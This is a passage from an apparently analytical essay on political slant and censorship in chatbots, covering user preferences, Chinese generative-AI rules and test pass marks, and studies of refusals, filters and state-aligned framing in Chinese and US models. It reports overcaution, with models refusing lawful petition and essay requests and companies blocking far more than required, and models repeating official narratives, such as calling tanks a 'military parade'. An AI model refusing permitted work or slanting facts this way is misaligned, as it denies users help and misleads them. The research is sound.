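*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured how closely the language of American daily newspapers resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress, for example whether a newspaper wrote "death tax" or "estate tax". Readers preferred like-minded newspapers, and their preferences accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in slant. The owner's identity explained far less. If chatbots worked the same way, their customers' politics would eventually matter more than the politics of an owner like Musk.

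Both outcomes have precedents. Hall cites research by Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin finding that almost 90 percent of urban American dailies covering politics in 1870 advertised a link to a party. Neutral reporting spread in the twentieth century, as printing became cheaper and journalism became a profession. Social media has recently split along political lines, with progressives on Bluesky and Trump's supporters on Truth Social.

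Chatbots differ from newspapers in ways that mostly weaken the case that their norms will split. Many American dailies served a single city, so one could lean right in Texas while another leaned left in Massachusetts. A chatbot company sells the same model in both states. Politics is also a small part of what it sells. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that only 8 percent of US adults were using chatbots for that purpose, while *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 38 percent of employed adults used them for tasks at work.

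Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can also tailor its answers to each user. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked political questions in their own accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These results are preliminary.

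If companies developed this kind of tailoring further, partisans would have less reason to switch chatbots. Users would get increasingly different answers from the same model, and a survey that tested each model without memory would miss the differences. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured something close to this in 2023. According to Schaul, he wanted a default version as neutral as possible, with personalisation for users who understand neutrality differently.

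### What users want from political answers

The best-known evidence that Americans prefer neutral chatbots is a study by Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer of Stanford, which Harrison (2025) describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven.

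The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. Respondents found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they would be more likely to use a model that wrote them. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave unslanted answers the highest quality ratings. According to Hall, people preferred them even to answers that matched their own party's views.

That doesn't quite settle what people want, because the same respondents judged both slant and quality. Someone who agrees with an answer may call it good and unslanted even if an opponent would see a clear slant. Grimmer told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that he thinks perceived slant affects whether people return to a model, but respondents only reported what they would do, and the study didn't follow their later use.

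In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with the ratings by fixing the slant of some answers in advance. For each of 20 controversial issues, they had GPT-5.4 write an answer from each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. They also collected the default answers of five models. 7,434 Americans stated their own positions and rated answers without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the average approval for GPT-5.4's answers, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

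| GPT-5.4's answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

People slightly preferred answers from their own side, contrary to what Hall reported. A balanced answer lowered approval by 0.06 points in either group, compared with 0.27 for an answer from the opposing side. If the balanced answer lies halfway between the two sides, doubling the distance multiplies the loss by about 4.5, close to the fourfold increase that d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse assumed. But the halfway position is a guess, and approval isn't the same as willingness to pay.

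Judging by the same figures, replacing GPT-5.4's default with the balanced answer would lose 0.03 points among liberals and gain 0.08 among conservatives. Replacing it with the conservative answer would lose 0.24 among liberals and gain 0.14 among conservatives. A company that sells one model to everyone therefore risks little by shifting towards balance and much more by shifting towards one party. A separate conservative version would be worth building only if conservatives cared enough about its 0.06-point advantage over the balanced answer to switch or pay extra.

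Competition might split norms on a few issues. On abortion, the balanced answer lost 26 percent of conservatives' approval, and on moving police funding to social services it lost 14 percent of liberals' approval. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". Such uneven demand would support exceptions on particular issues better than a split on every issue.

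### Whether partisans choose different chatbots

So far, Republicans and Democrats don't seem to use very different chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats used a chatbot. In an undated consumer survey by EMI Research Solutions, *From "I've Heard of That" to "I Use It"*, 56 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and the platforms ranked in the same order for both parties. In the same firm's *Who Knows Generative AI?*, Grok was slightly more familiar to Republicans than to Democrats (18 against 15 percent) and Claude was equally familiar to both, though familiarity is a weak substitute for use.

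Political professionals differ more. The American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey* (2026) breaks down by party which AI tools members said they used.

| Tool | Democratic consultants | Republican consultants |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini | 48% | 56% |
| Claude | 45% | 34% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 16% | 33% |
| Grok | 5% | 25% |

The partisan gap is largest for Grok, but far more Republican consultants used ChatGPT than Grok. A smaller survey of 68 campaign professionals also found that nearly all Grok users were Republicans but, unlike the AAPC survey, found ChatGPT more popular with Republicans than with Democrats. *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, the newsletter behind the smaller survey, calls ChatGPT "the Republican tool", but with so few respondents, the ChatGPT result may be due to chance.

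Organizations can choose different chatbots without wanting different political answers. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini. An official told Axios, in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), that Gemini works well with the committee's existing tools.

People sometimes switch chatbots for political reasons. After OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026 and Anthropic refused one, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 percent in a day, to about four times the previous day's number, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). That may still be a small share of ChatGPT's users. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the country, though the analytics firm Similarweb warned that wider interest in AI tools could explain part of Claude's growth, according to Invezz's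 *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). People were reacting to the companies' conduct, so a company could lose customers this way even if its model's answers were unobjectionable. Some cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a pro-Trump group, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

### When one country's rules spread abroad

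A government can change products far beyond its borders without persuading any other government to copy its laws. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on global business. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she sets out five conditions for it:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
- Its regulators have the expertise and the powers to enforce their rules.
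- They choose stricter rules than other governments do.
- Companies can't escape the rules by moving elsewhere, because the rules apply to whatever they sell in that market.
- Companies can't cheaply divide the product by market, so they follow the strictest rules everywhere.

The condition about strictness doesn't fit political norms well. A factory that meets the world's lowest limit on a toxic chemical also meets every higher limit. But if one government forbids chatbots from describing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and another requires them to describe it accurately, neither rule is a stricter version of the other. No single answer satisfies both, so a company has to offer a different version in each market or leave one of them.

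If a rule required different pretraining data, building a separate model for one country would be expensive, and a company might well prefer to use the same data everywhere. A rule about the chatbot's answers is much easier to confine to one country, because the company can look up a user's location and change only the system prompt or the filter there. The company would still have to test the local version in every language and after every update.

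OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes such an arrangement. OpenAI plans to adapt one global model to each country, and it was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. In ChatGPT, localisation may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a country's law requires an omission, ChatGPT is supposed to tell the user in each affected response what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI is thus prepared to confine legally required omissions to particular markets, which Bradford's last condition rules out.

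Testers would have to compare ChatGPT's answers across countries to see whether OpenAI keeps these commitments, which cover only products it offers directly to consumers. The company's bans on helping with persecution or mass surveillance apply to every use of its models, but it makes no such general promise about the balance of facts in chatbots that other organisations build on them.

Published weights are harder to vary by country, because everyone who downloads them gets the same file. Meta dealt with this in 2024 through the Llama 3.2 licence, which withheld rights to the image-reading models from people and companies based in the European Union and left the models unchanged for everyone else. Meta had blamed the decision on the unpredictability of European regulation.

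## What Chinese law requires and how companies carry it out

Chinese law holds a company responsible for whatever its chatbot writes, but describes only vaguely what the chatbot must not write. A national standard turns that description into tests with pass marks. Companies add filters because training alone doesn't make a model reliable enough.

### The 2023 Interim Measures

The main text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven government bodies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued in July 2023. AGORA (2023), a database of AI laws, provides an unofficial English translation.

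Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy and freedom as well as patriotism. It also prohibits content that:

- incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system
- endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image
- incites separatism or undermines national unity and social stability
- promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity
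- is "fake and harmful"

American developers also try to stop their chatbots from promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, but the Chinese rule also bans subversion, separatism and harm to the nation's image. The Measures don't define these terms, so a company has to decide for itself whether, for example, an accurate account of a famine harms the nation's image.

The Measures cover anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. A bank that runs a model only for its own analysts is exempt, as is a university that only does research. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC notifies other agencies under Article 20, and they can take "technical measures" against the service, such as blocking access.

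Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, these services include general-purpose chatbots.

Article 21 sets no fines of its own but refers regulators to the Cybersecurity Law and several other laws. Where those don't cover a violation, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The legislature has since amended the Cybersecurity Law. While it was considering the change, Singh reported in *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* that the aims included stronger risk checks and safety oversight for AI.

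### Turning the duty into tests

The standard now in force, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" in its number means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but its stated purpose is to support filing and testing, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to meet it. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

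The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to subversion, age discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets. Companies test for these risks with sets of prompts called question banks, which they must update at least once a month.

| Test | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
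| Refusing forbidden questions | At least 300 questions from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| Answering permitted questions | At least 300 questions from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | At least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data of each kind | At least 98% acceptable |

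A model that refused everything would fail, because the permitted questions must include at least 20 on China's political system, 20 on its history and 20 on its heroes and martyrs. The model has to discuss these subjects without harming the nation's image. According to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, an undated repost of Financial Times reporting, engineers therefore had to ensure that models gave politically correct answers to questions such as "Does China have human rights?"

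Only three of the 31 risks are distinctively political: subversion, harm to national security or the nation's image, and separatism. The question bank for the safe-answers test must include at least 50 questions on each, or 150 of 2,000, so a model that got all 150 wrong and everything else right would still pass with 92.5 percent. But the bank for the refusal test must include at least 20 questions on each, or 60 of 500, and a model that answered all 60 would refuse at most 88 percent of the questions and fail. On paper, then, the standard requires a local exception for a small set of political requests.

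The 90 percent mark in the safe-answers test applies to text that comes directly from the model, so a company can't pass with filters alone. The standard therefore suggests that companies use the question bank to improve the model and fine-tune it on examples that human annotators have checked for safety. It also requires companies to screen what users type and to suspend service to those who repeatedly enter prohibited material. The keyword library for these checks should contain at least 10,000 entries and be updated at least once a week.

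Companies must sample every source of training data before collecting from it and exclude any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard doesn't specify a proportion. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes the legal duty as excluding everything the Communist Party considers politically sensitive. The tests are less strict, since a 2 percent allowance could leave 200 gigabytes of unacceptable text in a 10-terabyte corpus.

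A companion standard on training data took effect on the same day. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* translates a 2024 draft because CSET had found no public copy of the final version. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the main standard while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

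In 2026 the government added rules alongside the Interim Measures without replacing them. On July 15, separate measures took effect for chatbots that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Earlier that month, the CAC asked for comments on a 94-article revision of its general rules for internet services. The draft has a new section on AI, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). It would forbid using algorithms to disrupt online opinion or evade supervision, and it would give regulators new sanctions, such as stopping a service from signing up new users.

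### Filing, audits and campaigns

Companies police their own chatbots under the CAC's supervision, the same arrangement China uses for social media. CAC teams have audited Chinese models with a strong focus on "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment report that Pan and Xu quote. An appropriate response needn't be a refusal, so the auditors seem to check for much the same thing as the standard's tests.

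A service has to complete a national filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). An app that just calls a filed model through an API only has to register with a local office and display the model's name and filing number. The latest totals come from the CAC's two-monthly notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 2025 totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Subtracting each year's additions gives the earlier totals.

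| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

More services completed filing in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446). The totals are cumulative and don't show how many applications the CAC turned down or how many services have since closed. The 955 apps also matter for norms because each is built on a model that has already been through the filing process.

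The CAC also runs campaigns, including one against the misuse of AI. In that campaign's first phase, between April and June 2025, the regulator removed more than 960,000 pieces of content and acted against more than 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). These numbers are a poor measure of political censorship, because the campaign mostly targeted face-swapping, cloned voices and missing labels. Shanghai officials also pursued tools that digitally undress people and unregistered AI services, as TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported.

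But the campaign also affected political answers. According to the CAC's account, which Pan and Xu quote, the AI company Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources", and 360, a security and search company, improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. A four-month campaign that began in April 2026 also examined whether large models had registered and how their safety reviews worked, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

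### One question on its way through a chatbot

Nothing in the Measures forbids a chatbot from answering "Xi Jinping" when a user asks, "Who is the leader of China?" For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put this question and 79 other potentially sensitive ones to five Chinese services in March 2025, with web search switched on. They asked each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each of the 240 prompts five times.

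A filter checks each question before the model sees it. Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot, blocked the question about China's leader at this stage in simplified characters but not in traditional ones. In both scripts, Kimi, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao all blocked questions about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what "May 35th" means (a coded way of writing June 4, the date of the massacre). Each of the four filters blocked the same prompts in all five runs. The filters often blocked different questions in English than in Chinese. Qwen, for example, blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered both in Chinese.

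If the question gets through, the service may search the web. Kimi stopped 121 times after the search results had come back. Baidu's chatbot stopped 69 times after the results had come back and 38 times before it had any to show. Seven of the 33 web domains that the services returned most often in their searches are inaccessible in mainland China, including Wikipedia and the New York Times.

DeepSeek answered 22 percent of the time when it had searched, compared with 88 percent when it hadn't. Search results may bring in material that sets off the filters. But DeepSeek determined when to search, and it may have searched mostly for the more sensitive questions. Baidu's chatbot answered far more often after completing a search than after abandoning one.

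The model then starts to write, and another filter checks the answer as it appears, so users sometimes see an answer for a moment before it disappears. DeepSeek withdrew its answer about China's leader in at least four of the five runs in every language, because the answer contained Xi's name. In one run Qwen's model wrote that Xi was the leader, and the service replaced the sentence with a warning about "inappropriate content". Output filters were much less consistent than input filters. Across the services, an output filter blocked the answer to a prompt at least once in 349 cases, but in only 29 of those did it block the answer in all five runs. A model words its answer differently each time, and some versions avoid whatever triggers the filter.

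| Service | Prompts blocked at least once, of 240 | Where most blocks occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79%) |
| Kimi | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | Input (89%) |

Sometimes the model itself refuses, as it learned to do in training, without a filter blocking the answer. Ablove and colleagues counted 57 such refusals in 6,000 runs. DeepSeek accounted for 36 of them, including a refusal to say what happened during the Great Leap Forward. No prompt produced a refusal every time. Training can also change the content of an answer. When the researchers asked in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed, Qwen replied in one of five runs that he hadn't been dismissed and that this was a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, it mentioned reports of an extramarital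 affair.

The 57 refusals are a poor measure of how much political training the models had received. The count leaves out slanted answers like the one about Qin, and a question that the input filter stops never reaches the model. The researchers ran their tests from outside mainland China, eight months before the current standard took effect, so users in Beijing may now see different responses.

### Why companies block more than they must

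All five services come under the same Measures, but Baidu's chatbot blocked 13 times as many prompts as Doubao. Part of the gap may come from differences between the models, since an output filter has nothing to remove from a bland answer. Much of it is probably because the companies guess differently about what the regulator will tolerate.

Uncertainty can make a company censor far more than the rule requires. Suppose a company gains 1 unit from each answer and loses 1,000 from each violation. It should then refuse any question with more than a 0.1 percent chance of producing a violation. If one question in a hundred on some topic is forbidden and the company knows which, it can refuse that one and answer the other 99. If it can't tell them apart, each carries a 1 percent risk, ten times the limit, so it should refuse all 100.

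Article 9 of the Measures holds a provider responsible as the producer of the content, so a chatbot company can't blame users for it as a social network might. Article 14 requires the provider to remove any illegal content it finds, retrain the model and report the content to the authorities. Regulators can also close a service. Ablove and colleagues cite reports that two small services had to shut down because they didn't meet the legal requirements.

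A company risks less by refusing too much than by refusing too little. A developer in Shanghai said of the 5 percent limit on refusals that "once they go live, no one pays attention anymore", according to Eulerpool's repost, which adds that some major models had banned the subject of Xi entirely. This is one anonymous remark, but the blocked answers about China's leader fit it well. If testers read the limit literally, it covers only the model's own refusals, so a company could pass with a model that rarely refuses and then put a much stricter filter in front of it.

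Competition gives companies a reason to be less cautious, because users can leave a chatbot that keeps changing the subject. Doubao blocked only 6 percent of the prompts, so a large company can evidently be much less strict than Baidu.

### Why the rule need not bind published weights

The Measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 22 defines a provider as someone who uses the technology to provide such a service. This is narrower than Pan and Xu's description, which says that every Chinese model needs government approval before release. On this reading, a company that only publishes model weights has nothing to file, and whoever uses the weights to run a public chatbot in China becomes the provider. The Measures don't mention published weights, however, and a company based in China might be reluctant to rely on this reading in case the CAC disagrees.

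Developers also couldn't carry out many of the duties for copies that people run on their own computers. They can't monitor what people type, suspend those who break the rules or stop an answer halfway through. The standard extends filtering to models that run on a user's device, but it relies on official activation and on keyword library updates whenever the device goes online. Someone who downloads bare weights can skip both. Ablove and colleagues note that the open versions of the models lack the blocking they observed in the hosted services.

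By contrast, refusals and official phrasing that a company trains into a model stay in the weights unless the company trains a separate version for publication. It would then have to pay for post-training and testing twice.

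## How far Chinese models' answers differ, and on what

Chinese models differ from Western ones mainly on Chinese politics, where they also differ a great deal from each other. The size of the gap between Chinese and Western models depends on the developer, the language of the request and whether researchers count anything besides refusals.

### Refusals and false answers, 2023 to 2025

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions cover events that censors had removed posts about from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and subjects whose Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. The table shows refusal rates for questions in Chinese.

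| Model | Country | Year | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Three GPT and two Llama 2 models | US | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 2.8% |

Seven of the nine models date from 2023 and are now outdated. The other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, are from 2025, and DeepSeek has released several newer models since.

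False answers separate Chinese from non-Chinese models less clearly than refusals do. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the non-Chinese range at 8 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Such an answer could come from deliberate training or from a lack of training data, since censors have deleted much of the Chinese-language text about Liu.

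Pan and Xu checked in three ways whether something other than regulation could explain the refusals. When they repeated the questions in English, the models refused somewhat less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The gap between the two groups was much narrower on 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that users of the censored search engine Baidu can read about. Pan and Xu also compared release dates, and ChatGLM, the only Chinese model whose version predates the Interim Measures of August 2023, refused least. But this is only one model, and they suggest that its academic origins might explain the result equally well. They note that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

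### Changing only the place

Liu and colleagues tested current models in September 2026, including four from China (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four from the United States (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). They began with the 58 matched pairs of political and non-political harmful requests.

| Developers | Political requests refused | Non-political requests refused |
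|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.8% | 100.0% |
| US | 64.7% | 94.3% |

The Chinese models refused more requests of both kinds than the American models did, by 24.1 points on political requests and 5.7 on the others. The difference between those two gaps, 18.4 points, is weak evidence of political censorship because it could easily be chance. About a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). The difference also comes entirely from two permissive American models, Gemini and GPT-4o, which refused 20.7 and 60.3 percent of the political requests. Without them it is −0.9 points. Claude and GPT-5.5 refused political requests about as often as the Chinese models did. The Chinese models had also reached the ceiling on non-political requests, so the test couldn't have detected any further caution there.

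Liu and colleagues ran a much sharper test by varying where the same request is set. They wrote 216 lawful, non-violent requests from an "ordinary citizen" on 18 topics, such as pension reform and voter identification. Some ask for help organising a petition, boycott or peaceful protest, and others for help writing an essay or opinion piece. Each request has a Chinese version, a foreign version and a version set in invented towns, which differ only in the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the refusal rates for the English requests. Its last column shows how much more often a model refused to help with organising than with writing.

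| Model | Request about China | Same request about another country | Extra refusals for organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 |
| Chinese average | 86.1% | 24.0% | +27 |
| US average | 22.9% | 0.0% | +15 |

Kimi, for instance, offered a practical framework for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models refused 28.5 percent of the requests set in invented towns, close to the foreign rate, so the difference comes from mentioning China rather than from mentioning a place. A model that avoided politics in general would have refused all three versions about equally often.

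Doubao accounts for most of the refusals about other countries; the other three Chinese models refuse under 12 percent of those requests on average. Yet Doubao blocked by far the fewest questions when Ablove and colleagues tested Chinese chatbots in 2025. Most of those questions asked for information, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for practical help. A company can apparently restrict practical help much more than information, though Doubao may also have changed between the two studies.

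American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, which is harder to attribute to Chinese law. Nearly all the requests they refused involved organising, mostly against the government. They may treat organising a protest in China as dangerous for the user, and Chinese models could have learned the same caution. If Chinese models would have the same 23-point gap as American models without Chinese regulation, that leaves about 39 of their 62 points unexplained. This is a rough estimate, since there were only four models on each side.

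### Organising and criticising

The comparison between organising and writing comes from research on Chinese social media. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan (the same Pan as in Pan and Xu) and Margaret Roberts found that censors left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together to act. Complaints can help a government learn about local problems, but a crowd is a threat even if it gathers for a cause the government likes.

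Liu and colleagues therefore included requests on both sides of each policy. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all three settings.

| | Writing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| In support of the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Against the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |
| Both | 32.6% | 59.7% |

The Chinese models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help write criticism of it. A developer who only wanted to protect the government's reputation would have made them do the opposite. Organising as such was not the main problem either, since the models refused to help with group activities like a charity book drive only 8 points more often than with solo tasks. But there were only 12 such non-political requests, and the contrast with political organising is no longer statistically significant in a test that accounts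 for the small number of Chinese models (four).

The pattern doesn't hold for every company. DeepSeek refused about equally often whether the user wanted to organise people or just to write. Of the four models, those that reacted most strongly to the mention of China tended to react least to requests about organising people.

The models also refused a lot of plain criticism, which censors in the 2013 study often tolerated. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi could usually distinguish criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese only to sort the same requests, the three correctly labelled 95.2 percent of the political writing tasks as not involving mobilisation. Doubao refused to sort requests about political organising in China 61 out of 72 times, but refused only once on all the others. The models' makers may prefer many needless refusals to one forbidden answer, or extra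 safety training may have spilled over from other sensitive subjects.

### What a count of refusals misses

The same four models look much more even-handed in Chinese. The gap in refusals between requests about China and those about other countries is 18 points, compared with 62 in English.

Counting only refusals overstates this improvement. In Chinese, 23 percent of the answers to political requests deflected or gave only heavily qualified help, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting these answers as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese to 32 points, which removes about a third of the difference between the two languages. The models probably still treat the two kinds of request more alike in Chinese. AI reviewers labelled the Chinese answers, and human coders have so far checked only a sample of the study's responses.

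A model can also answer fluently and repeat the official version of events. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this in models that interpret images. The researchers showed nine small open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, photographs of subjects such as the 1989 protests, Xinjiang and Taiwan, and in some tests named the subject in words instead. Two AI judges decided whether each of 21,708 responses advanced the Chinese government's narrative, which the researchers call state-aligned framing. One response described a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade", and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre. Software that searches for the usual words of refusal found only 4.6 percent of the state-aligned answers.

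The most striking result concerns four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Refused | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Counting only refusals would make Qwen look more open, although it repeated the official line about seven times as often as before. It is less certain that Alibaba changed its approach, because the newer models also write about four times as much per answer, which leaves more room for official phrases. They may also be better at recognising what a photograph shows, and a model has to recognise an event before it can repeat the official line on it. The nine models used state-aligned framing 36.5 percent of the time when the researchers named a subject in words, compared with 9.8 percent when the researchers showed a picture of it.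 Better image recognition could therefore explain part of a rise across generations. Comparing the four generations only on subjects named in words would help to separate this effect from a change in Alibaba's approach.

Deciding what counts as state-aligned also takes judgement, and the three human experts who checked a sample often disagreed. The experts confirmed 86 percent of the cases that the main AI judge flagged, but it flagged fewer than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

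Chinese models used state-aligned framing in 12.9 percent of their answers, compared with 4.0 percent for the two non-Chinese models. With only two non-Chinese models, that difference isn't statistically significant, and its size depends on which judge rated the answers. The evidence for an effect of language is stronger, because every model used more state-aligned framing in Chinese than in English. For the non-Chinese models, the rate was 1.6 percent in English and 6.4 percent in Chinese.

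### Agreement with the Party's narratives

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. It tested three DeepSeek models against four from OpenAI and Anthropic.

In December 2025 CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It used a larger set of questions than before, so the new scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The score measures what share of the Party's talking points on a question a model's answer agrees with, averaged across questions. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, as high as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI describes as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Kimi scored 7 percent in English and even lower in Spanish and Arabic. Even the most heavily censored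 models left out or contradicted about three quarters of the talking points in Chinese. A refusal presumably repeats no talking points, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is uncensored.

CAISI is not neutral. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Academic studies have found similar effects of country and language, so CAISI probably did not invent the pattern, but the size of its scores depends on which narratives it chose.

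The figures are also becoming dated. CAISI has since examined newer Chinese models without publishing narrative scores for them. CAISI (2026) measured the capabilities and costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and safeguards. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2.

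More recently, Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the models gave balanced answers 17 to 41 percent of the time. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. Aleph Alpha sells its own models and, like CAISI, may benefit if customers distrust Chinese ones.

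### How much Chinese developers differ

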